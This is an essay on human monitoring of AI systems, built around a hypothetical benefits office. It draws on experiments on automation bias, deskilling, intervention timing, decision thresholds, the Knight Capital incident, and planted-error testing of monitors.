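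With a benchmark, a monitor can compare answers instead of making an expert judgement. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, someone first establishes the right answer independently and keeps it as a verified reference. The checker then recomputes quantities from the inputs and uses quoted evidence to locate where the AI's answer diverges from the reference. In the benefits office, a caseworker could decide fifty claims a day without seeing the system's results, and the analyst could compare the two sets of awards. If the system's error rate rose to 10 per cent, the comparison would reveal about five errors on the first day. At the usual rate of 10 errors in 10,000 claims, it would reveal about one a month.

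Someone also has to know whether the benchmark is right. A monitor who repeated Robodebt's comparison with tax data would have found no error in its debt notices. But the calculation spread annual income evenly over the year, so people who had worked for six months and honestly claimed benefits for the other six seemed to have hidden earnings. To see the mistake, a monitor had to know that benefit entitlement depended on income in each fortnight.

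### Unequal treatment

A layperson with the right figures can sometimes detect a problem that an expert reading files would miss. Suppose one in ten claims comes from a recent arrival, and an AI system refuses 30% of these claims but only 20% of the rest. A caseworker who reads fifty claims a day will see about five from recent arrivals. She would expect one refusal among them at the 20% rate and one or two at the 30% rate. She can't tell the difference from such small numbers, and each refusal may look reasonable. A lay analyst with the whole day's figures sees 300 refusals among 1,000 claims from recent arrivals, where the rate for everyone else would produce 200, and that gap is far too large to be chance.

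The analyst can see the gap between recent arrivals and other people only if the office records who is a recent arrival and someone compares the groups. She can't tell from the gap alone whether the system is treating anyone unfairly, because many recent arrivals may not yet have lived in the country long enough to qualify. A caseworker can tell her about the residency rule, and she can then compare only people who meet it.

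Such patterns are hard to see from single cases. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's grading algorithm disproportionately harmed students from disadvantaged backgrounds, which a teacher could not have seen from one student's lowered grade. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The clinicians who routinely used the model had not detected its decline.

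Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen as evidence that human oversight can also introduce inaccuracies and biases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the experiment, in which participants read pretrial case files, some with an algorithmic risk score, and decided what should happen. Someone who judges one defendant at a time can't easily notice such a bias in their own decisions.

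Laypeople are least able to detect individual awards that are wrong but plausible. Suppose the system counts a lone parent's child maintenance as income, although the law excludes it. Her award is slightly too low, but its size is ordinary and it breaks no rule on the office's list. If the system repeats the mistake on hundreds of claims, the average award to lone parents may fall enough for the analyst to notice, but only someone who knows the rule and opens the file will find a single mistake.

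### Do experts catch what others miss?

Most experiments on expertise come from medicine and concern this last kind of deviation, a plausible but wrong output in a single case. The mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists is one of the clearest, because Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared three levels of experience. The radiologists had to place each mammogram in a standard category, and the results were:

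| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that observed its radiologists only when the AI was right could not have told which of them would catch the AI's mistakes. Experience made a large difference when the AI was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were unreliable. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without one.

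*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers with different levels of experience assessed brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false mark. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. With so few readers, one or two unusually good or bad ones could explain much of the difference between the groups.

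The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues was much larger, and experts did less well in it. It compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case history and a piece of advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system.

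The radiologists were more accurate overall and rated the wrong advice more harshly than the other physicians did. But 28 per cent of them gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Only 28 per cent of radiologists and 17 per cent of the others rejected the wrong advice both times. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount in both groups, so expertise did little to reduce its effect.

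The radiologists also rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they followed it just as often. An organisation therefore can't assume that experts who say they distrust a system will catch its mistakes. None of the measured personal characteristics, including professional experience and attitudes, predicted which physicians would be misled.

Teaching people about AI does not seem to substitute for either kind of competence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. *Position* (2026) argues that getting used to an AI tool does not make people better at reasoning about the subject. It proposes a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding of the task that a person must retain to oversee a system meaningfully. The threshold would be more useful to employers if it came with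 a way to measure it.

### From single cases to monitoring

None of these experiments involved a monitor, and their participants saw wrong advice far more often than the benefits monitor sees wrong awards. Even the least expert participants in the X-ray experiment were physicians, so the results may underestimate how often a layperson would accept a wrong diagnosis. A data analyst reviewing benefit awards has no comparable training in benefits law.

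The results apply more directly to the caseworker who checks the claims the monitor flags. Much like the physicians, she sees a single case and a decision the system has already made. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing a case themselves. They suggest that an AI system might mislead physicians less if it gave advice only on request. The benefits office could hide the system's award until the caseworker had calculated her own. This would take longer than glancing at the award and agreeing with it, but the check would be more independent.

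These experiments reveal little about whether a caseworker would notice a strange daily total sooner than an analyst. Research on recommender systems suggests that some local knowledge can be shown on the analyst's screen. According to *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), earlier studies found that information about the circumstances of a decision improved people's judgement, whether or not the AI was accurate, and that people could benefit from a summary as well as from details. For example, a note on the benefits dashboard that a cannery had just laid off 300 workers would help the analyst interpret the rise in claims, although someone would have to keep such notes up to date.

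### Can debate help a layperson judge?

An AI system might be able to present a technical question in a form that a layperson can judge. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with debates between language models. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read, quoting from it as evidence. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

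One model could argue that the student is entitled to the payment and another that he is not, each quoting the regulations. The analyst would then judge which quotation decides the claim. This is easier than knowing the regulations herself, but she depends on the models to find the relevant rule. If neither model mentions an exception for students with children, she has no way of knowing that it exists. Khan and colleagues' experiment also had only two possible answers to each question, whereas the right award to a lone parent could be any of hundreds of sums.

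Later experiments have been less encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different kinds of AI assistance for people checking facts, and analysed the examples on which the AI was unsure. Where the AI's verdict was wrong, people who read a debate did no better or worse than people without help. Evidence and search results did not produce a significant improvement either. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning.

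Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple methods meant to help people verify the work of an AI model more capable than they are. They also found no overall advantage from these methods in two studies of people checking a model's answers. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, so a general warning about mistakes was evidently not enough to make the methods work.

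Average accuracy can hide the important figure, which is how often people are right when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's output improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain small enough to be chance. When people saw a wrong answer, they adopted it more than half the time.

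Suppose an aid of this kind helped the benefits analyst accept 95 per cent of correct awards instead of 80 per cent, while she still caught 4 of the day's 10 errors. Her overall accuracy would improve by about 15 percentage points. The caseworkers would have roughly 1,500 fewer correct claims to check, but no fewer claimants would receive a wrong award. An authority that tested the aid only on average accuracy might wrongly conclude that it could replace an expert.

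### When explanations help and when they mislead

Explanations have a similar problem. In a follow-up to the chest X-ray experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians advice with or without marks on the image showing where the problem was (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The marks improved the average performance of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 per cent, bringing them roughly level with the radiologists. The radiologists' own improvement of 3.4 per cent was not statistically significant.

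All the advice in this experiment was correct. The marks may have helped the less specialised physicians see the abnormality for themselves, or just made the advice more convincing. If they only made it more convincing, marks in the wrong place would mislead people too. The 2023 paper cites earlier evidence that explanations make people rely more on advice even when it is wrong.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes another study, of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, where explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, explanations did not significantly increase how closely people followed the AI's suggestions. Some participants commented that the factors the system gave as reasons made no physiological sense. That should make a doctor suspicious,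 but a layperson would probably not have noticed it.

An explanation helps a layperson more if she can check it. If the benefits system reports that it refused a claim because the claimant's savings were above the limit, the analyst can look up both figures. She couldn't check a fluent paragraph about the claimant's "overall financial position". She still doesn't know whether a child's savings account should count towards the total. But if the explanation also cites the rule for including it, and a caseworker has confirmed that the system interprets the rule correctly, she can check the refusal by comparing the total with the limit.

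Even with a good explanation, a monitor without domain expertise should usually leave the award to a caseworker, because people who overrule a more accurate system tend to make its results worse. In one task described in Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, an AI system identified fake reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent.

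Experts can have this problem too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomised trial in which physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Expertise therefore justifies letting someone overrule a system only if the expert is more likely than the system to be right about the disputed case.

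### Does expertise fade when AI does the work?

Experts may also lose their skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people build and maintain competence through practice, and that they lose that practice when an AI system does the work for them. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the ability to notice that an important clause is missing. It concludes that oversight deteriorates as people hand more work to better systems, and raises the question of whether the person overseeing a system could still do the job without it. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators in 1983.

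The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the doctors began using AI routinely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The drop is worrying, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of it. The review treats the result as a signal that needs further research.

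A more recent trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
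| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The trial counts against rapid loss of skill, but it doesn't support the hope that working with AI would teach inexperienced doctors to find more polyps on their own.

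The study doesn't rule out a slower or smaller loss of skill. Each doctor performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer after it was removed. The measure also excluded examinations that revealed only polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so doctors could have become worse at finding the smallest polyps without affecting the results. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, which may be one reason the two studies' results differ. Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether skills fade, how quickly, and whether beginners or experienced doctors would lose more.

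The argument from practice is also stronger for some jobs than for others. A data analyst who monitors refusal rates has never decided benefit claims, so she has no caseworker's skill to lose, and requiring her to decide claims without AI would give her practice at a different job. She needs to keep up her knowledge of the system, and watching its output and investigating its faults can help her do that.

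A good overseer does not always need to be able to do the work unaided. The World Economic Forum article mentions GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts answer about 65 per cent correctly and the leading model about 94 per cent. If an expert and the model disagreed on one of these questions, the expert would usually be wrong. More practice might narrow the gap but would not make the expert's disagreement a reliable sign of a model error. Checking the model's calculations or sources might work better.

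The argument applies fully to the caseworkers. They write the rules that the analyst checks, make the independent decisions she compares with the system's awards, and judge the claims she cannot. If they lose touch with benefits law, the analyst's lists and comparisons will slowly become wrong, and she won't be able to tell. The article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. The caseworker who decides fifty claims each day without first seeing the system's results already gets that practice, so the same hours of work can maintain both her skill and the office's benchmark.

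## What does a monitor need in order to intervene in time?

A monitor who has recognised a deviation still has to choose a response, carry it out and get the system into a safe state before the harm occurs. All of this has to fit into one time budget:

noticing + interpreting + deciding + acting + reaching a safe state < time until harm

Suppose that at nine in the morning the benefits system starts approving almost every claim, and the office sends its payments to the bank at midnight. The monitor notices at three in the afternoon, spends two hours with a technician finding the fault, and needs another hour to reach the manager who can authorise a pause. She finishes with six hours to spare. If she had noticed at ten in the evening, the same steps would have taken until one in the morning, an hour after the payments went out.

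The office can give the monitor more time to intervene even if she works no faster. If the bank lets the office recall payments until noon the next day, even the monitor who noticed at ten in the evening and finished at one in the morning has eleven hours left to recall the payment.

### When the budget is a few seconds

Drivers have far less time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. It defines takeover time as the time from that alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis it cites, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

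An average is a poor basis for design here, because some drivers take much longer than most. The time also depends on circumstances such as traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

The driver also needs time after first touching the brake. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into the takeover time, which ends when the driver starts to act, and a buffer for what follows. Earlier studies recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. In those that also reported takeover times, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and left a buffer of 6 seconds, more than two thirds of the total.

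Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used recordings from real roads to study cars with partial automation, whose drivers supervise throughout and may take over without an alert. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

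After a monitor acts, the situation may still take some time to become safe. Taking over did not necessarily make the situation more dangerous, since the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to work.

Takeover times also exclude the time a monitor needs to notice a problem, because they are measured from an alert, which a monitor may not get. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess their own limits, and may not hand over control even when they register high uncertainty. It cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky and so could not warn its driver about it.

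Earlier alerts help only up to a point. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm and ignore it. If the monitor still cannot complete the steps in time, the organisation has to change the system. It could hold outputs for longer or, as Sterz and colleagues suggest, design the system so that the monitor can slow it down, though neither is possible with emergency braking.

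### How sure does she have to be?

A monitor can save time by acting before she knows what is wrong, but some of her stops will then be needless. Let F be the cost of a needless stop, M the cost of missing a deviation, and p the probability that there is a deviation. On average, stopping costs (1 − p) × F and carrying on costs p × M. Stopping is therefore cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

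p > F / (F + M)

If a missed deviation does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a 1 per cent probability of deviation. A monitor who always stopped at exactly that probability would make 99 needless stops for every deviation she caught. Together, those needless stops would do as much harm as catching the deviation prevented, so she would break even.

The reasoning behind this is general. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies it to software that sorts cases into classes, which should choose the option with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same formula for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treating a healthy patient corresponds to a needless stop.

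In the medical version, the benefit of treatment is how much better a patient with the disease does with treatment than without it. M should likewise include only the harm that a stop would prevent. If the monitor acts after half the harm has occurred, M falls from 99 to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. Delay therefore weakens the case for stopping, even as evidence of a fault grows.

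The formula also allows a fairer judgement of the benefits monitor who paused the system on 29 of 250 working days, only 4 of them with good reason. On the days she paused because something looked odd, the probability of a deviation was 4 in 29, about 14 per cent. On the other 221 days it was 1 in 221, about 0.5 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, she was right to pause on all 29 days and to leave the system alone on the rest. Her manager would have a case for discouraging the pauses only if the harm from a needless pause were more than about a sixth of the benefit from a justified one.

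If a missed deviation cost 999 instead of 99, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent. Even her quiet days would be above it, so the rule would require her to pause every day. An office in that position should have officials approve claims rather than let the system pay any by default.

### Acting without being able to judge the case

A low threshold helps a monitor who lacks domain competence. The data analyst who sees approvals jump to 95 per cent after a year of steady figures can't tell whether the new awards are right, but she only has to judge whether there is at least a one in a hundred chance that something is wrong. A jump that large surely meets that threshold.

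She is much worse placed to change a single award. Wrongly cutting a correct award may do about as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, so she should change an award only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. To judge that, she would need to know benefits law.

F is lower for interventions that are easy to undo. If the analyst holds only the unusual awards until a caseworker has reviewed them, F for a needless hold might be 0.1 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to about 0.1 per cent. The hold also gives the caseworker time to find out whether a full stop is necessary. The caseworkers' time still limits how many awards the analyst can hold.

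Setting F and M does take domain competence. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that doctors and patients typically weigh the two kinds of harm subjectively, and that the weighing varies from person to person. If an office left the weighing to whoever was on duty, its threshold would change from shift to shift. A benefits expert could estimate F and M in advance, and an analyst could use past data to turn them into a rule, such as "pause if approvals exceed 90 per cent".

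Experience in medicine suggests that people may not follow such a rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calls the threshold model one of the most significant advances in medical decision-making, but reports that doctors have not used it widely. Its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those doctors use in practice. Possible reasons include regret, a tendency to weigh the harm of treatment differently from the harm of disease, and applying the model to situations it does not fit. A monitor may also find it hard to stop a system that is 98 per cent likely to be working properly, even if she should according to the arithmetic.

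### Five kinds of intervention

The AI Act mentions disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately. According to the contents list published by DIN, the draft European standard on human oversight gives each of them its own clause and has another for moving the system to a safe state. The differences matter because each intervention requires different knowledge.

| Intervention | In the benefits office | What the person must know |
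|---|---|---|
| Disregard | take one award out of tonight's payments and give the claim to a caseworker | that the award is doubtful |
| Override | replace the award with another sum before the office pays it | the right sum |
| Reverse | undo a decision that has already taken effect | the right outcome, and what the wrong one has already caused |
| Pause | hold all of tonight's payments | how long they can wait |
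| Stop | shut the system down and pay urgent claims by hand | which state is safe and how to reach it |

A reviewer who must approve each decision can disregard an output by withholding approval, but a monitor needs a control that removes the award from the payment run, because it will otherwise be paid without the monitor's approval.

Even highly trained people can fail to override a system they do not understand. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The pilots knew how to fly but lacked system competence. They had too little information about the software and inadequate training on it, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. This contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

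An organisation can decide faster by choosing interventions in advance. In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that policies or guidelines prescribe from those that people work out on the spot. They also describe an intervention between correcting one output and stopping everything. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, the clinical lead can suspend the system for only the conditions where it has gone wrong. The benefits office could similarly pause awards to lone parents and keep paying everyone else.

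### Who decides what is safe?

A monitor who knows too little to override a decision may still be able to pause or stop the system. But a halt affects everyone who depends on the system, including claimants whose awards were correct. Gaube and colleagues include both the possible harm from a wrong intervention and the harm from doing nothing among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible.

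Whether a state is safe can depend on the time. Payments that the monitor pauses at two in the afternoon can wait until the midnight run without anyone noticing. If she pauses them at five to midnight on the day before rents are due, thousands of families may be short of money by morning. The monitor needs to know how late the payments can safely stay paused.

The monitor can't work out how to halt the system safely during an emergency. The provider has to establish beforehand what the system does when someone halts it, for example whether it loses half-processed claims or pays them twice after a restart. The benefits authority has to identify the people who can't wait and arrange another way to pay them. Together they can then give the monitor a short instruction, such as to hold everything except emergency payments and call the duty caseworker by eight in the evening. She needs little expertise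 to follow that instruction and reach the safe state, but even an expert in benefits law may hesitate to halt the system if neither the provider nor the authority has prepared for it.

### Seeing the problem and doing nothing

According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer has causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access), self-control and fitting intentions. A monitor lacks causal power if her organisation ignores what she does, even if her stop button works. She also has to know which action would reduce the risk. A reflex can count as self-control, as when someone hits the stop button just before a factory robot would have injured a worker.

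A person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up a monitor's effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting.

Competence is a means to the four conditions rather than one of them. In their view, a competent person is more likely to acquire the necessary knowledge and use her power well, and someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. But a better display or a colleague on the telephone might supply part of what the monitor lacks. Time pressure makes the conditions harder to meet. With only a few seconds to react, she may not understand the situation, and if the button works only for an instant, she has no causal power either.

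A monitor can see a fault clearly and still fail because she lacks authority, even if she knows the field well. When Ofqual was preparing its grading algorithm, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but according to the EDPS, the society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

Other monitors have the authority to intervene but are afraid to use it. The EDPS observes that people may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Suppose the benefits monitor would be reprimanded for a needless pause, but nobody would be likely to trace a missed fault back to her. If a needless pause is four times as bad for her as a miss, the threshold formula gives her a threshold of 80 per cent, although the office's is 1 per cent. By the time she is sure enough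 to act, the payments may have gone out.

Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay more attention when they must account for their decisions. But they point out that people who must file a report after every override may let an output stand if they think they could not justify changing it. The benefits office could balance this by also requiring a note from anyone who lets the system run after an alert. A written rule for pausing would help too, since the analyst could then cite the rule instead of defending a personal judgement about benefits law.

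Having no real options may also change how people see their role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that people without a choice watch less carefully. But a monitor whose managers cancel every pause could easily start to feel that faults are not her concern.

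Adding a second monitor can create a risk that neither acts. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, because responsibility could be spread between them. The organisation needs to specify which of them should intervene.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its share orders to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

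The software took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones. Knight had written new code to prepare it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The new code reused a flag that had switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On the eighth, the flag still switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disabled this check, and Knight had not retested the function.

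The first warnings came at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them, although stopping the software then would have prevented the whole loss.

Once the market opened, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Its software turned 212 customer orders into millions, and in 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of trading.

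As the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected them from several sources. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, so staff had to know the figure already. The screen also gave no automatic alerts, and its reports became inaccurate when heavy trading made it fall behind.

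Knight's technology team used the time it had to search for the cause while the software went on trading. The firm had no procedures for such an incident and, according to the SEC, its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers as well, which made the problem worse.

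Knight needed to understand the fault exactly to make that repair, but not to disconnect the software. A needless disconnection would have been expensive, since the software handled about 1 per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares. But the position was far above its limit and still growing, so a fault was so likely that this possible expense hardly mattered. A junior employee could have made the decision with the limit on the screen, an instruction to disconnect when the account exceeded it, and a working switch of the kind that EU trading rules now require. Disconnecting after one minute rather than 45 would have left Knight with far fewer unwanted shares to sell.

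## How can an organisation train monitors and test whether monitoring works?

An organisation that relies on a monitor should first write down when the monitor must act, because it cannot train or test people for a job it has not defined. Knight Capital had not done this for its staff.

### Writing the job down

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues includes a template for this. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. It then describes who oversees the system, with what tools and authority, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

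The organisation can describe this oversight separately for each of three layers. People in the real-time layer watch outputs and can stop or change them before they do harm. People in the systemic layer study results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. Anyone who finds a risk they cannot deal with can pass it to another layer, so the benefits analyst does not have to know benefits law.

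Her instructions for the real-time layer might look like this. The figures are invented, but a real office would have to choose similar ones.

| What she watches | When she acts | What she may do alone | Whom she calls | Answer due within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims approved, normally 80% | above 90% or below 70% | hold all but emergency payments | duty caseworker and technician | 30 minutes |
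| Claims with no declared income, normally 1% | above 2% | hold those claims | technician | 1 hour |
| Size of each payment | above the cap | hold that payment | duty caseworker | 2 hours |
| Awards that break a written rule | any | hold that award | duty caseworker | 2 hours |
| Incoming data | no update for 15 minutes | hold all but emergency payments | technician | 15 minutes |

The office should set the deadlines by working backwards from the midnight payment run. Suppose approvals jump from 80 to 95 per cent and all the extra approvals are wrong. About one in six approved claims is then wrong, so a caseworker who checks eight of them at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding no error. With twenty claims, the chance is about 3 per cent. At 15 minutes per claim, two caseworkers need two and a half hours to check twenty between them. If the analyst calls them at eight in the evening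 and they start within half an hour, they finish by eleven and have an hour to release the correct payments. If she calls at ten, they can't finish before midnight, and the payments have to stay on hold overnight.

The instructions also need a default for when nobody answers. The hold could stay in place while the analyst calls the next person on a list. If it lapsed after thirty minutes instead, the wrong payments could go out because one person's phone was dead.

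A technician and a senior caseworker could form the systemic layer. Each week they would compare the system's awards with those caseworkers had decided independently, and look for drifts too slow to cross the analyst's thresholds. In the compliance layer, a lawyer could compare refusal rates between groups every month and check that the system still applies the law correctly. A lawyer doing these checks might have recognised that a scheme like Robodebt was unlawful.

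Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases. One was a hiring system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager oversees individual cases and can ignore a score. A technician watches error rates and fairness measures across groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue.

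Writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed the risk that neither of two overseers would act. In the completed template, the technician and the compliance officers may each stop the scoring at their own discretion and report problems to the other. The template gives no figure at which either must act. If the technician saw scores falling for non-native speakers, he might report it and wait for a ruling, while the compliance officers assumed he would stop the system if the problem were serious. The hiring manager's duties also conflict, because she is responsible for filling posts quickly and assessing an applicant herself takes longer than accepting the score.

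The benefits office can reduce this risk by naming one person to act at each threshold. The analyst should not fill in the template alone, because Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers required domain, technical and governance expertise. Their four cases show that people can use the template and that it helps them find gaps. But the cases don't show that organisations using it catch more errors, because the paper's co-authors filled it in themselves as a paper exercise.

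### Planting errors

Measuring how many errors a monitor catches requires knowing where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs and the organisation analyses how people respond. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise, with data similar to those the system will handle in real use.

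AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because in live operation it could lead to a real error. If the benefits system cut a real family's award as a test and the monitor missed it, the family would be short of money.

Airports nevertheless plant errors in live work. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After detecting it, the screener learns that the threat was fictional. Missing the picture puts nobody in danger. Airports also use the results to find screeners who perform poorly (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, under an EU regulation, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work.

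The benefits office could plant invented claims in the same way. One claim could show an invented student receiving an award that students cannot have. The payment software would remove the claim before midnight, whether or not the monitor had flagged it. AESIA's objection is weak here because no real award changes.

A fault in the whole system is harder to plant safely. To fake a jump in approvals, the office would have to show the analyst false totals. She might then hold thousands of real payments, or miss a real fault that the false totals hid. It is safer to run this drill on a copy of the system, as AESIA recommends.

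### Do planted errors improve detection?

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted targets can help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10 per cent of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. They raised almost no false alarms either way. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, the hit rate rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent.

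The improvement was narrow, though. In another experiment, people searched for two different letters, but for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Detection of that letter improved by 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect, while detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often and did not search more of the display, which may explain the difference. An office that plants only overpaid students may therefore teach its monitor to look at students without improving detection of overpaid lone parents.

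The first experiment also used two planted targets for every real one, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. One planted error a day among 10,000 claims would hardly make errors seem more common. The office could still use it to measure the monitor's performance, but should not expect it to improve her detection much.

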